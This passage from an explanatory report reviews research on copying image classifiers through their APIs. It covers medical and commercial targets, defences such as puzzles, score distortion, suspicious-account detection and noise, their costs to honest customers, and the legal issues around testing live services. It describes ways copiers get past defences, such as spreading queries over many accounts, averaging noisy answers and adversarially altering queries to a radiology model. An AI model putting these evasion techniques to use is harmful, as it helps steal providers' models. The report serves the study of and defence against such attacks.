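| Classifier | Accuracy | COVID-19 images recognised | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 89.91% | 83.43% | – |
| Copy, random images | 65.97% | 40.13% | 70.59% |
| Copy, k-center images | 65.55% | 57.32% | 68.49% |
| Copy, random images with QueryWise | 63.87% | 33.12% | 71.22% |

QueryWise lowered accuracy by two points, and the copy it produced missed two thirds of the COVID-19 images. It raised fidelity, but the percentages are consistent with a test set of 476 images, so the gain over random selection would be three images.

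Images from the same website have much less in common than images from the same hospital and machine. According to *Accelerating COVID-19 Differential Diagnosis with Explainable Ultrasound Image Analysis* (2020), the training clips vary in resolution, frame rate and device. This variation may be why the lung copies did worse, although the lung and gallbladder experiments also differ in target, disease and size. Whatever the reason, the copying paper's claim that medical classifiers are easy to copy with public images rests mainly on the gallbladder result.

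### Testing defences

Raj and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the target's answers to mislead a copier. They tested them on a simplified version of the gallbladder target, against three older copying methods but not QueryWise. The table gives accuracy.

| | No defence | Maximum Angular Deviation | Adaptive Misinformation | Gradient Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 89.34% | 80.32% | 88.52% | 86.88% |
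| Copy, random frames | 75.40% | 78.68% | 62.29% | 69.67% |
| Copy, frames chosen by entropy | 74.59% | 64.75% | 65.57% | 75.40% |
| Copy, k-center frames | 70.49% | 72.13% | 72.95% | 79.50% |

Raj and colleagues conclude that no defence reliably works, since each left at least one copy as accurate as before or better. A reviewer replied that the defences did reduce accuracy in some cases. Adaptive Misinformation is the best example. With it, the target classified one fewer of the 122 images correctly, while two of the three copies classified 16 and 11 fewer correctly. This result is promising, but one small test set can't establish it. Maximum Angular Deviation did much worse. It made the target wrong on 11 more images, a loss few hospitals would accept, and still failed to stop two of the copies.

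### Copying a model that writes X-ray reports

In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) copied a medical model without using any medical images. Their target was CheXagent, a research model that writes reports from chest X-rays. Orekondy and colleagues had already copied an eye-disease classifier using everyday photographs, but a report-writing model given such photographs produces repetitive text that seldom mentions disease.

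To get more varied answers, the researchers started with 500 small pictures of everyday things from CIFAR-100 and trained a substitute on the target's reports. They then used a public language model to write descriptions of normal and abnormal chests. They altered each picture so that the substitute would produce one of these descriptions, then sent the altered picture to the target. In one case, an altered mushroom led the target to report an enlarged heart and low lung volumes. The process took 1,500 queries.

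Each report's score measured how well its findings matched those in a radiologist's report. On one large X-ray collection, the target scored 20.7, while the substitute scored 0.7 before copying and 15.6 after. Unaltered pictures gave 12.5. The substitute reached about three quarters of the target's score, but the target's score was low.

The method worked worse when it started from real X-rays than from everyday pictures, scoring 7.9 compared with 14.1 at the same strength of alteration. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the alterations, which distorted the X-rays. The result therefore doesn't mean that everyday pictures are better queries than scans. It also doesn't carry over easily to classifiers, which return much less information.

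### What specialist labels do to the cost argument

The gallbladder experiment allows a rough check of the exception Shafran and colleagues made for medical imaging. Basu and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on 1,133 labelled images and got 76.2% accuracy. The best ResNet-50 copy got 72.95% from 5,000 answers. If the images are free, 5,000 answers cost less than 1,133 labels only when the price of an answer is below about 23% of the price of a label. At $10 per label, the limit is $2.27 per answer, so copying would be cheaper unless a medical vendor charged far more than the general services do.

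A builder can also benefit from unlabelled videos. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 first on the same 64 videos without labels, then on the labelled images. The resulting model was right about cancer on 87.7% of the test images, compared with about 81% for the best copy. Newer general ultrasound models, such as the one in *US-JEPA (2026)*, may give builders an even better starting point, though copiers could use them too.

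Access to scans and diagnoses matters more here than the price of labels. A hospital already has biopsy results from treating its patients, so it has little reason to copy a classifier. A company with no hospital partner can't buy those results from crowd workers, so the API may be its only source of labels, but it will also struggle to find scans to send. Copying most helps someone who has plenty of scans and permission to use them, but no diagnoses to go with them. Even they would have to pay for clinical testing and regulatory approval before selling the copy as a diagnostic tool, and copying makes neither cheaper.

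## Can a provider make copying unprofitable?

A provider can discourage copying without making it impossible. Someone who copies an image classifier to save money will give up once a copy costs more than building a classifier from scratch. But most countermeasures also affect honest customers, who may get worse labels, less useful scores or higher bills.

Ullah and Khojasteh measure this trade-off by comparing the accuracy that a copier loses with the accuracy that customers lose:

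$$R=\frac{\text{points of accuracy lost by the copy}}{\text{points of accuracy lost by the target}} .$$

They treat $R=1$ as the break-even point, because a provider could get that result by deploying a worse classifier. If a defence ruins the scores but leaves the labels correct, a sensible copier will train on the labels instead, so $R$ should count only the loss that remains after that switch. Other defences leave accuracy alone and make the copier send more queries or pay more for each one.

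### Charging everyone more

The simplest measure is to raise the price. If images are free, copying becomes unprofitable once the copier's answers cost more in total than the builder's labels. But customers who could pay people to label their images will use the API only if each answer costs less than a label. A price can meet both conditions only if the copier needs more answers than the builder needs labels.

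On CIFAR-10, a copier with good images needs fewer answers than a builder needs labels. The break-even price for 45,000 answers is 5.3 cents each, more than 50 times what Amazon charges and more than the 4 cents crowd workers charge. The gallbladder copier, however, needed several times as many answers as a builder needed labels. A vendor could therefore make copying unprofitable and still charge customers less than a specialist would, by pricing each answer between about a quarter of the specialist's fee per label and the full fee.

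Quotas, like prices, can burden legitimate customers more than copiers. A limit of about 120 images a day would make a copier wait a year for 45,000 answers, but a shop with 100,000 product photographs would wait more than two years. A provider who wants to deter copiers without losing such customers has to treat the two differently.

### Puzzles that are harder for copiers

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes making customers spend computing time on a puzzle before the API releases an answer. The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable string of bits. The customer's computer must find characters to add to a text from the provider so that the function's output starts with $k$ zeros. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, but the provider can check the solution by running the function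 once.

The puzzles get harder as an account's queries reveal more about the target model. To estimate how much each query reveals, the provider trains 50 to 250 networks on its own images and has them vote on the query. An answer reveals more when the networks disagree. The provider adds up these estimates for each account and compares the total with what it would expect from an honest customer. The time needed to solve the puzzles grows exponentially with the gap.

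The researchers tested six kinds of extraction. These are three of the results for CIFAR-10.

| Images sent to the target | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, with extra unlabelled images for training | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30,000 | 8.2 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Generated by DFME | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

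An honest customer with 9,000 images waited 23% longer. The copier with CIFAR-100 images waited 174 times as long, or one day on one computer. That day would cost $15 at 62 cents an hour, the price of Google's small machine. DFME's extra month would cost about $450, compared with $13,200 for its queries at Amazon's prices. The puzzles in this experiment would therefore slow copiers down without making copying unprofitable.

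A provider could set harder puzzles, but the method relies on honest customers sending images like those the target model was trained on. A customer with unusual photographs would face the same puzzles as a copier. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) raises this problem for general-purpose image networks, where almost any query could be legitimate.

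Dziedzic and colleagues also tested copiers who knew about the defence. Some chose images that seemed likely to get easy puzzles, but this usually produced a worse copy. Copiers could also spread their queries over several accounts. To prevent this, the researchers suggest setting the puzzle difficulty separately for each query, but they did not test this. Yang and colleagues later compared puzzles with other defences and reported that puzzles lowered the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.3 points, which is odd because a puzzle delays an answer without changing it.

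### Distorting the scores

A provider can withhold or round its scores to give a copier less information, or it can return scores designed to mislead. In ADS-C, Ullah and Khojasteh's proposed method, the provider trains a small private network as a stand-in for the copier's model. For each image, the provider estimates which changes to the scores would make the stand-in worse, and shifts the scores in that direction.

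An earlier version of this method, designed for language models, applies the same strength of distortion to every query. On CIFAR-100, a moderate strength lowered the target's accuracy by 12.2 points and the copy's by only 5.9, so $R$ was 0.48. The distortion had changed many of the target's labels, especially for images where two classes were nearly tied.

ADS-C avoids this by calculating a safe strength for each image:

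$$\lambda(x)=\min_{j:\,c_j>0}\frac{z_t-z_j-m}{c_j} .$$

Here $z_t$ is the target's raw number for its top class, $z_j$ is the number for a rival class, $c_j$ is how much each unit of distortion closes the gap between them, and $m$ is a small safety margin. If husky leads wolf by 3 and each unit closes the gap by 2, the provider can apply almost 1.5 units before the label changes. The provider uses this limit or its chosen strength, whichever is lower, and leaves the scores unchanged if the gap is smaller than $m$.

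The target's labels, and therefore its accuracy, stay exactly the same. The table shows the accuracy of substitutes trained on 50,000 in-distribution images.

| Task | Trained on normal scores | Trained on distorted scores | Trained on labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.44% | 51.80% | 81.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.34% | 29.95% | 47.01% |

ADS-C harms customers who use the scores, although Ullah and Khojasteh say it does customers no harm. The shop that automatically accepts labels scored above 0.9 would be relying on distorted numbers. A copier can ignore the scores and lose almost nothing. Against such a copier, ADS-C protects the provider no better than withholding the scores would, and the shop might prefer no scores to misleading ones.

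To hurt a copier who uses only labels, the provider has to return some wrong labels. The researchers tested this by lifting the safety limit for a random 10% of images. On CIFAR-100, the target lost 6.4 points and the copy trained on labels lost about 8.5. By their calculation, $R$ was 1.35 on CIFAR-100 and 1.07 on CIFAR-10, which is little better than deploying a worse classifier.

### Training a target that is harder to imitate

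A provider can also build the distortion into the target itself. Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu (2025), in *DivQAT*, do this during quantization, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits so that it can run on small devices. Normally the provider trains the quantized network to give correct labels. DivQAT also trains it to give different scores from the original network, using the loss

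$$\mathcal L=H(y,f_Q(x))-\alpha\,D\big(f_Q(x)\,\|\,f_L(x)\big),$$

where $f_L$ is the original network, $f_Q$ is the quantized one, $H$ is the cross-entropy with the true label $y$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger $\alpha$ pushes the two sets of scores further apart.

The researchers tested DivQAT against three existing copying methods: Knockoff Nets with up to 50,000 real images, and DFME and MAZE with 20 million generated ones. The table shows how many points of accuracy the provider's model and the copy each lost when DivQAT replaced ordinary quantization.

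| Task | Lost by the target | Lost by the Knockoff Nets copy | Lost by the DFME copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 20.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| Traffic signs | gained 0.4 | 1.9 | 29.9 |
| House numbers | 3.5 | 11.8 | 77.4 |

Against Knockoff Nets, $R$ ranges from 0.7 on CIFAR-10 to 3.4 on house numbers, and on traffic signs the provider loses no accuracy. Khaled and colleagues say that DivQAT does not compromise accuracy and report a largest loss of 3.66 points, but they measure that loss against the original network. Ordinary quantization improved accuracy on all four tasks, so a provider that chose DivQAT over ordinary quantization would lose as much as 6 points.

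The results against DFME look better, but some of its copies were already inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, DFME's copy of the ordinary quantized target was only 51% accurate, whereas Truong and colleagues had reached 88.1% on a standard target.

DivQAT worked better when combined with Deception, an earlier method that distorts scores after training. Compared with ordinary quantization alone, the combination lowered the CIFAR-10 target's accuracy by 0.7 points and the Knockoff Nets copy's by 6.5. On CIFAR-100, the drops were 0.5 and 10.9 points. These are good trade-offs for a provider, but the copiers in these tests trained on the scores and did not adapt to the defense. Khaled and colleagues acknowledge that DivQAT might not work against copiers who use only labels.

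### Looking for suspicious accounts

If a provider can recognise copiers, it can give them useless answers while still answering other customers normally. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, look for groups of queries that differ from the target model's training images. One unusual picture of a truck is weak evidence, because honest customers submit unusual pictures too. But if an account's recent images that the model labels as trucks differ as a group from the trucks in the training set, the API treats the account as suspicious and starts returning random answers.

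D-ADD reduced the accuracy of copies of a CIFAR-10 target almost to the level of random guessing. It fell from 87.1% to 12.4% for Knockoff Nets with CIFAR-100 images, from 91.1% to 10.5% for DFME, and from 89.0% to 10.2% for DFMS, which uses only hard labels. The target's accuracy on its own test images did not change on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100.

Customers whose pictures come from elsewhere may get worse results. The researchers tried photographs of the same kinds of animals and vehicles from STL-10, another public collection. When they set the detector to accept 95% of these honest queries, it also accepted 5.7% of the copier's queries. The other 5% of honest queries would get random answers. Mei and colleagues do not report how much accuracy such customers would lose in the main experiments.

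Mei and colleagues also tested a copier that adapted by mixing some in-distribution images with the CIFAR-100 ones. With 5,000 such images, the copy was 27.5% accurate under D-ADD, compared with 89.4% without it. Copiers could also use several accounts, but Mei and colleagues estimate that they would need thousands. That is a serious obstacle for a small copier but may not stop a large one, since Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the campaigns against Claude.

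Model-Guardian, the defence that Yang and colleagues propose, looks for computer-generated images. Image generators leave faint artifacts, which are easier to detect after a transformation that removes most of the picture's content. Three detectors, trained on images from different kinds of generator, check each query. If any of them flags it, the API returns flattened scores:

$$p_k'=\frac{p_k+r}{1+Kr},$$

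where $p_k$ is the original probability for class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes and $r$ is a fixed number. With $r=0.5$, the husky scores of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22. The top label stays the same, so a wrongly flagged customer still gets the right one. After 50,000 queries, the provider cuts off the account if the detectors have flagged more than half of them.

Yang and colleagues tested Model-Guardian against seven data-free copying methods, with budgets of 10 to 20 million queries. On CIFAR-10, it cut the accuracy of DFME's copy from 88.1% to 11.8% and that of DisGUIDE's from 94.0% to 14.9%. Its detectors caught about 95% of generated images and wrongly flagged about 4% of real ones.

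Most of this protection comes from detecting the account and cutting it off. DFME's copy reached 53.5% against flattened scores alone and 15.2% against detection and cut-off alone. A cut-off after 50,000 queries defeats DFME, but a copier who sends 5,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion would finish long before reaching that limit and could ignore the flattened scores. Model-Guardian recognised 94% of Stable Diffusion's images in a separate test, but the researchers did not test whether it would stop this kind of copying or a copier who adapted to the defence. They acknowledge that it cannot resist several accounts working together.

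Trying to avoid detection can make the copy less accurate. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on a text classifier, choosing less conspicuous queries reduced the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. It also lowered the detection rate from 84% to 70% when the copier's queries made up 5% of the traffic, but at 10% or more the detector still caught the copier every time.

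### Giving suspects worse answers

Detectors sometimes flag good customers, and cutting those customers off is expensive. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests keeping suspicious accounts open but making their answers less accurate by a chosen amount. The provider does this by adding random noise to the raw numbers used to calculate their scores.

The difficulty is choosing the amount. The same noise that barely affects one classifier can ruin another whose top two classes usually have closer raw numbers. Caliber therefore measures the noise relative to the typical gap between those two numbers:

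$$v=\frac{\sigma^2}{S^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $S$ is the median gap. The provider tests different amounts of noise on images it already has and fits a curve that relates $v$ to accuracy. It can then choose an accuracy, such as 75% of the normal level, and read off the noise required. Across 25 combinations of image classifier and dataset, the result differed from the chosen accuracy by an average of 1.1%.

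The researchers tested Caliber against extraction by training a ResNet-110, the target, on half of CIFAR-100's training images and giving the copier the other half, 25,000 images, without labels. The table shows the accuracy of the target's answers and of three substitutes trained on the target's scores.

| | No noise | 95% of normal | 85% of normal | 75% of normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 64.0% | 60.7% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
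| ResNet-56 copy | 59.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 49.3% |
| ResNet-110 copy | 61.0% | 59.5% | 55.1% | 50.2% |
| VGG-16 copy | 60.1% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 51.5% |

At the 75% setting, the target's answers lost 16.8 points of accuracy and the copies lost 8.6 to 10.8, so $R$ was between 0.5 and 0.65. All three copies became more accurate than the answers they had learned from, because errors in different directions partly cancelled out during training. Caliber would therefore be a bad defence if the provider applied it to everyone. If it wrongly flagged 2% of honest customers, honest customers would lose about a third of a point on average, but those 2% would lose a quarter of their accuracy.

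The researchers then let the copier adapt by sending each image several times and averaging the answers. Averaging $M$ answers with independent noise divides the noise variance by $M$. With 16 answers per image, the copy reached 60.4%, nearly the 60.5% it reached without the defence. Caliber therefore made a copy of this quality 16 times as expensive.

The copier now needs 16 answers for each label the builder buys, which would raise its bill at Amazon's prices from $25 to $400. That may still be cheap, since crowd workers would charge $1,000 to label the same images at 4 cents each. But a moderate price increase, to just over a quarter of a cent per answer, would make copying more expensive than building, and honest customers would still pay far less than for human labels.

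The provider can also use the same noise each time it receives the same image. The copy then stayed at 50.3% even with sixteen identical queries. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a determined copier could instead send slightly different versions of each image, which they did not test. Such versions are easy to make from photographs, so the copier's costs might not rise much further.

Unlike ADS-C, Caliber also affects copiers who receive only labels, because the noise changes some of the labels. At roughly the 75% setting, such a copy fell from 60.5% to 44.9%. A majority vote over 64 answers per image raised it to 56.0%.

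### Proving that a model is a copy

Watermarking adds a risk of being caught. The provider makes its model give unusual answers to a secret set of images, and a suspected copy that gives the same answers is evidence of copying. This could help the provider enforce a contract that bans copying. *CREDIT* (2026), a method for certifying ownership, includes tests on copies made by distillation and by random queries. But Dziedzic and colleagues point out that the owner needs some access to the suspected copy. Watermarking may therefore deter a company that wants to sell a rival service, but it does little against someone who runs a copy privately.

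### Copiers with the same images as customers

These defences work best against copiers whose images differ from those of ordinary customers. Shafran and colleagues found the same when they falsified a target's answers to unrelated images. A copier with in-distribution images, which resemble those of customers, is much harder to stop. Puzzles added only half a minute to 8,000 in-distribution queries, which produced the most accurate CIFAR-10 copy in the experiment. In D-ADD's adaptive test, a copy made with only the 5,000 in-distribution images was 70.5% accurate, compared with 27.5% when they were mixed with others.

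Mei and colleagues reply that someone with enough suitable images doesn't need to copy the target, because they could train a comparable classifier in other ways. But that person would still need labels, and for simple images an API is a much cheaper source than crowd workers.

Caliber worked against a copier with suitable images, but the experiment assumed that the provider had already flagged the account. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that providers can't reliably distinguish copiers from honest heavy users. A copier whose account isn't flagged gets the same labels as everyone else, which Ullah and Khojasteh describe as "exactly as informative as any accurate API must be". To make these labels less useful to the copier, the provider would also have to give worse labels to customers with the same kind of pictures.

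## Why do researchers seldom test live services, and what does that do to the evidence?

Researchers ran almost all the attacks and defences described so far on classifiers they had trained themselves. Attacking a live service would show more directly whether copying works in practice. But the researcher would know little about the target, couldn't stop it from changing and might break a contract.

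### Obstacles to testing a live service

Fees are a minor obstacle unless a method needs millions of queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* compared budgets and images using three collections of 45,000 images. Amazon would label them all for about $135, and the researchers could store most of the answers and reuse them. A single run of DFME would cost $13,200, and researchers usually need several runs to choose settings and rule out luck.

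The hidden training data and class list cause more trouble. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a researcher may be unable to measure the copy's accuracy on the target's original task, because the provider hides the details of that task. The service's classes may also differ from those in the researcher's test collection. For example, Amazon's emotion recogniser has eight classes, while the usual collections of faces have seven. The provider can also replace the model at any time, so anyone who repeats the experiment a year later may be attacking a different classifier.

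*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that live services reject random-noise images. An untrained generator produces such images, so methods that start with one may fail at the outset.

Testing live services also raises ethical and legal concerns. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that copying a company's model, even for science, may destroy its intellectual property. Providers' terms often ban the practice, and researchers are easier to sue than thieves because they publish what they did under their own names.

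### Legal protection for research

American law only partly protects such research. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. HackerOne, a company that connects researchers with firms that want their security tested, says this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The policy also doesn't stop a provider from suing.

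Another law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits bypassing technical locks on software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that US copyright authorities refused to exempt AI research from this law, but said that some common techniques don't violate it, including opening a new account after a ban and getting around a rate limit. Researchers testing model extraction might need to do both, and they could still face a claim under another law or the provider's contract.

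Voluntary promises from companies give researchers some legal protection. In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a "safe harbor" for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their systems in good faith, and to support them if someone else does. It doesn't protect researchers from companies that haven't adopted it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

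Even a policy that permits security testing may not suit extraction research. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic asks outside researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists. Researchers would find it hard to prove that a model can be copied if they could not copy much of it.

Two bills in the US Congress could increase the risk for foreign researchers. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, introduced in the House in April, covers any proprietary American model that customers reach through an API, which would include an image classifier. It defines querying a model to train another one as an attack if the terms of service specifically forbid that. It excludes only training that the terms or the owner allow.

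The bill's sanctions apply to foreign "entities of concern", which include any foreign person who carries out such an attack, not only those in China or Russia. Read literally, the bill as introduced would allow, but not require, the US government to sanction a university in Vienna for copying Amazon's classifier as an experiment.

FDD Action (2026) supports the bill and says it protects legitimate research, meaning distillation that the model's owner has approved. That does little for researchers who want to test a provider's security independently. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, also supports the bill but wants Congress to remove its reliance on terms of service and explicitly protect academic research and security testing.

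The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill unanimously by July. In August, senators introduced one with a similar purpose, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*. Either bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### What researchers do instead

Most researchers train a target model on a public collection of images and then attack it as if it were behind an API. This way, they know how accurate the target is, can query it for free and can publish everything another group needs to repeat the experiment.

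The drawback is that researchers keep choosing the same few tasks. Of the 47 papers on image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 38 use CIFAR-10 as a target task, 21 use handwritten digits, 18 use clothing and only eight use CIFAR-100. All but two use at least one of the first three. The targets also tend to be older networks, most often ResNet-34. None of the 47 papers includes an attack on a vision transformer, a gap that Raj and Varma's experiments partly fill.

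Few of the papers state a threat model, so Oliynyk and colleagues had to infer most of the assumptions from the experiments. In some papers that did state one, the experiments didn't match it.

Their review then sorts the papers by what the copier knows. There are four levels of access to data, three types of answer (hard labels, scores and explanations), and two options for the architecture (the same as the target's or different), which makes 24 combinations. A quarter of them have never been studied, and more than half have at most three papers each. In the most studied combination, with up to 11 papers, the copier has unrelated photographs, gets only hard labels and uses a different architecture. No paper tested what a copier could do with explanations and proxy data, although someone copying Google's custom classifiers could have had both.

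### Why the results are hard to compare

If two tests give the copier different information, their results can't show which method is better, because the information may matter more than the method. With Atli and colleagues' bird classifier, replacing the scores with hard labels cut the copy's accuracy by almost 37 points. If one paper had tested its method with scores and another had tested an equally good method with labels, the first method would have looked far better.

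Researchers could fix this by running both methods under the same conditions, but doing so sometimes changes the method itself. For example, a data-free method is no longer data-free if researchers give it real photographs.

Two papers in the same combination may still not be comparable. The 24 combinations leave out pre-training, which can make a large difference when queries are few. No single measure appears in all 47 papers, and papers that report the same measure may define it differently. Among 12 papers that measured transferability, the largest change allowed to a pixel ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, and larger changes fool more classifiers however good the copy is.

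Researchers have confused measures in work on live services too. Liang and colleagues write that *CloudLeak* achieved 81% fidelity against the emotion recogniser of Face++, a Chinese provider. The figure in *CloudLeak* is the copy's accuracy divided by the target's (58.10% / 72.10%, or 80.6%). Two classifiers with those accuracies could agree on far fewer than 80.6% of images.

### CloudLeak: six classifiers on five services

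In *CloudLeak*, Yu and colleagues copied six classifiers using at most a few thousand queries each. They started each copy from a pre-trained network and sent the target slightly altered photographs. Their method picks a guide picture from another class, then changes the photograph until the copy's internal features for it resemble those for the guide. The altered photograph looks almost unchanged to a person but lies near a border between classes.

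| Service and task | Who trained the target | Queries | Cost | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | The researchers | 2,150 | $2.15 | 77.93% | 76.05% |
| Microsoft, flowers | The researchers | 2,550 | $7.65 | 90.69% | 88.14% |
| Google, flowers | The researchers | 2,550 | not given | 89.22% | 88.14% |
| IBM, faces | The researchers | 3,320 | not given | 84.94% | 83.73% |
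| Face++, emotions | Face++ | 2,000 | $1.00 | 72.10% | 70.76% |
| Clarifai, offensive pictures | Clarifai | 1,500 | $1.80 | 92.10% | 91.60% |

For the first four targets, the researchers uploaded public images and had the service train a classifier, as Tramèr and colleagues had done in 2016. This is a good compromise because the researchers know the classes and have proper test images, nobody else's model gets copied, and the provider still chooses the network and training method. But such a target has only as many classes as the researchers give it, and these had no more than 102.

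Only the Face++ and Clarifai models were the providers' own. The altered photographs appeared to help a lot, because the same number of ordinary photographs produced copies that were 58.1% accurate for Face++ and 76.1% for Clarifai. It is less clear how much the Face++ copy learned from its target, because the researchers drew their queries from KDEF, a collection of 4,900 photographs of people acting out seven emotions. Each photograph's intended emotion is known, so anyone with the collection could train a classifier without an API.

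### InverseNet: Alibaba's pornography detector

Gong, Chen and colleagues, in *INVERSENET* (2021), copied a commercial detector that sorts pictures into "porn", "sexy" and "normal". They used only the labels and drew their queries from 135,325 pictures downloaded from the internet. The copy agreed with the service on 76.87% of test images after 1,000 queries and 80.53% after 5,000. The paper doesn't give the cost.

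The method first uses 45% of its queries on a varied selection of photographs and trains a substitute on the answers. It uses another 45% on photographs that are easy for the substitute to classify, and with these it trains a second network to turn a label into a typical picture for that label. The remaining 10% of queries are variations of the pictures this network produces.

The reconstruction, which gives the method its name, seems to add little. On targets the researchers had trained themselves, leaving out the final queries reduced agreement by only about two points. The Alibaba result is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how many of the test pictures were normal. If three quarters were, a program that always answered "normal" would have scored almost as well as the copy did after 1,000 queries.

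### Emotion recognition at four companies

Liang and colleagues used a simpler method on emotion recognisers. For each of four collections of faces, they sent 80% of the pictures to the service, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the resulting scores and measured fidelity on the other 20%.

| Collection of faces | Queries | Amazon | Microsoft | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (acted emotions) | about 3,000 | 77.78% | not tested | 73.61% |
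| FER+ | about 3,200 | 63.20% | 80.36% | 64.29% |
| RAFDB | about 12,200 | 63.53% | 85.01% | 66.76% |
| EXPW | about 26,700 | 71.09% | 84.31% | 68.40% |

The paper doesn't report costs, but at $1 per 1,000 answers the largest of these experiments would have cost about $27.

Fidelity depended heavily on which faces the researchers used to measure it. The copy of Amazon's service trained on KDEF had the highest fidelity of the four Amazon copies when tested on other KDEF pictures. On the other three collections, which contain more natural expressions, it agreed with Amazon only 33% to 37% of the time. The copy trained on EXPW agreed with Amazon 57% to 67% of the time on the other collections. A researcher who tested the KDEF copy only on KDEF pictures would have greatly overestimated how well it matched the service.

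Liang and colleagues also studied how the services had changed, using answers that another project had collected from 2020 to 2022. Only this part of the study compares copies of Google's emotion recogniser. Those records contained only the top score for each picture, so the researchers divided the remaining probability equally among the other emotions.

The biggest change was at Microsoft between 2020 and 2021. On FER+, the service became 3.0 points more accurate, and fidelity rose by 5.9 points. On the other two collections, over 99% of Microsoft's labels stayed the same and fidelity rose by about a point or less. Google changed 9% of its labels on EXPW over the same period, but fidelity fell by only half a point. Liang and colleagues found no clear sign that any company had added defences against copying. The Microsoft result fits the laboratory finding that more accurate targets are easier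 to copy.

### Which of these services still exist?

Several of the services are no longer available. Microsoft closed its emotion recogniser before Liang and colleagues could test it with KDEF. It did so to prevent misuse, such as stereotyping or unfairly denying people services. IBM withdrew its Visual Recognition service in 2021. Google's original AutoML Vision has also closed, and Microsoft is retiring Custom Vision.

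Amazon and Google still sell face analysis. Face++, Clarifai and Alibaba may no longer offer the classifiers that researchers copied, and any still available have probably changed. The results show that copying worked against commercial services a few years ago, but they can't establish how vulnerable a particular service is in late 2026.

### Do laboratory methods work on live services?

Liang and colleagues tested two popular ways to use fewer queries, semi-supervised learning and active learning, on both live services and their own CIFAR-10 classifier. The table shows fidelity after about 1,000 queries.

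| Method | Target | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | Own CIFAR-10 classifier | 49.46% | 79.21% |
| Semi-supervised learning | Microsoft, RAFDB faces | 77.36% | 78.67% |
| Semi-supervised learning | Microsoft, EXPW faces | 76.98% | 77.65% |
| Semi-supervised learning | Amazon, FER+ faces | 53.84% | 59.20% |
| Active learning | Own CIFAR-10 classifier | 48.12% | 58.57% |
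| Active learning | Microsoft, RAFDB faces | 76.74% | 76.45% |
| Active learning | Microsoft, EXPW faces | 75.94% | 74.56% |
| Active learning | Amazon, RAFDB faces | 53.52% | 52.14% |

Semi-supervised learning added almost 30 points in the laboratory but at most about five on the live services. Active learning added ten points in the laboratory but made the live copies slightly worse.

The laboratory target recognised objects and the live ones recognised emotions, so the comparison changes the task as well as the setting. The researchers could have separated the two effects by training and attacking their own emotion recogniser. The Microsoft copies also had little room to improve, because using all 12,200 RAFDB queries raised fidelity to only about 84%. That can't explain why active learning failed at Amazon, where the copy was still ten points below its final fidelity. So the experiment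 is good evidence that gains on CIFAR-10 don't carry over to every task, but weaker evidence that live services are the reason.

Altered photographs also gave mixed results, which conflicts with *CloudLeak*. Liang and colleagues tested two standard ways of altering pictures, with about 2,000 queries. Fidelity fell from 47.9% to about 45% for Face++ on RAFDB, but rose from 44.6% to about 50% for Amazon on FER+. *CloudLeak* used different faces and a substitute already trained to recognise people, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

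### From ten classes to thousands of labels

Some laboratory conclusions are likely to hold for live services. One is that the choice of images matters a great deal, as the KDEF copies showed. Another is that the copier doesn't need to guess the target's architecture. When Liang and colleagues tried four ResNets of different sizes, fidelity varied by less than 0.6 points at Amazon and 0.2 at Face++. Extra queries also bring diminishing returns on live services. Fidelity to Microsoft's service on RAFDB was 77% after 1,000 queries, and the next 11,000 added only about seven points.

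The exact percentages are much less likely to carry over to live services. Copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers can exceed 95% fidelity, but none of the copied emotion classifiers got much above 85%, even with full scores and up to 26,700 pictures. Emotions are harder to classify consistently than objects such as trucks, and the Face++ target classified only 72% of Yu and colleagues' test images correctly.

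Data-free methods are the least likely to work. Oliynyk and colleagues calculate that they usually need more than 100 queries for every image in the target's training set, and those images are mostly tiny. Nobody has shown that these methods would work on large photographs. Results don't always carry over even between laboratory tasks. One method that uses noise can copy a classifier of handwritten digits but fails on CIFAR-10.

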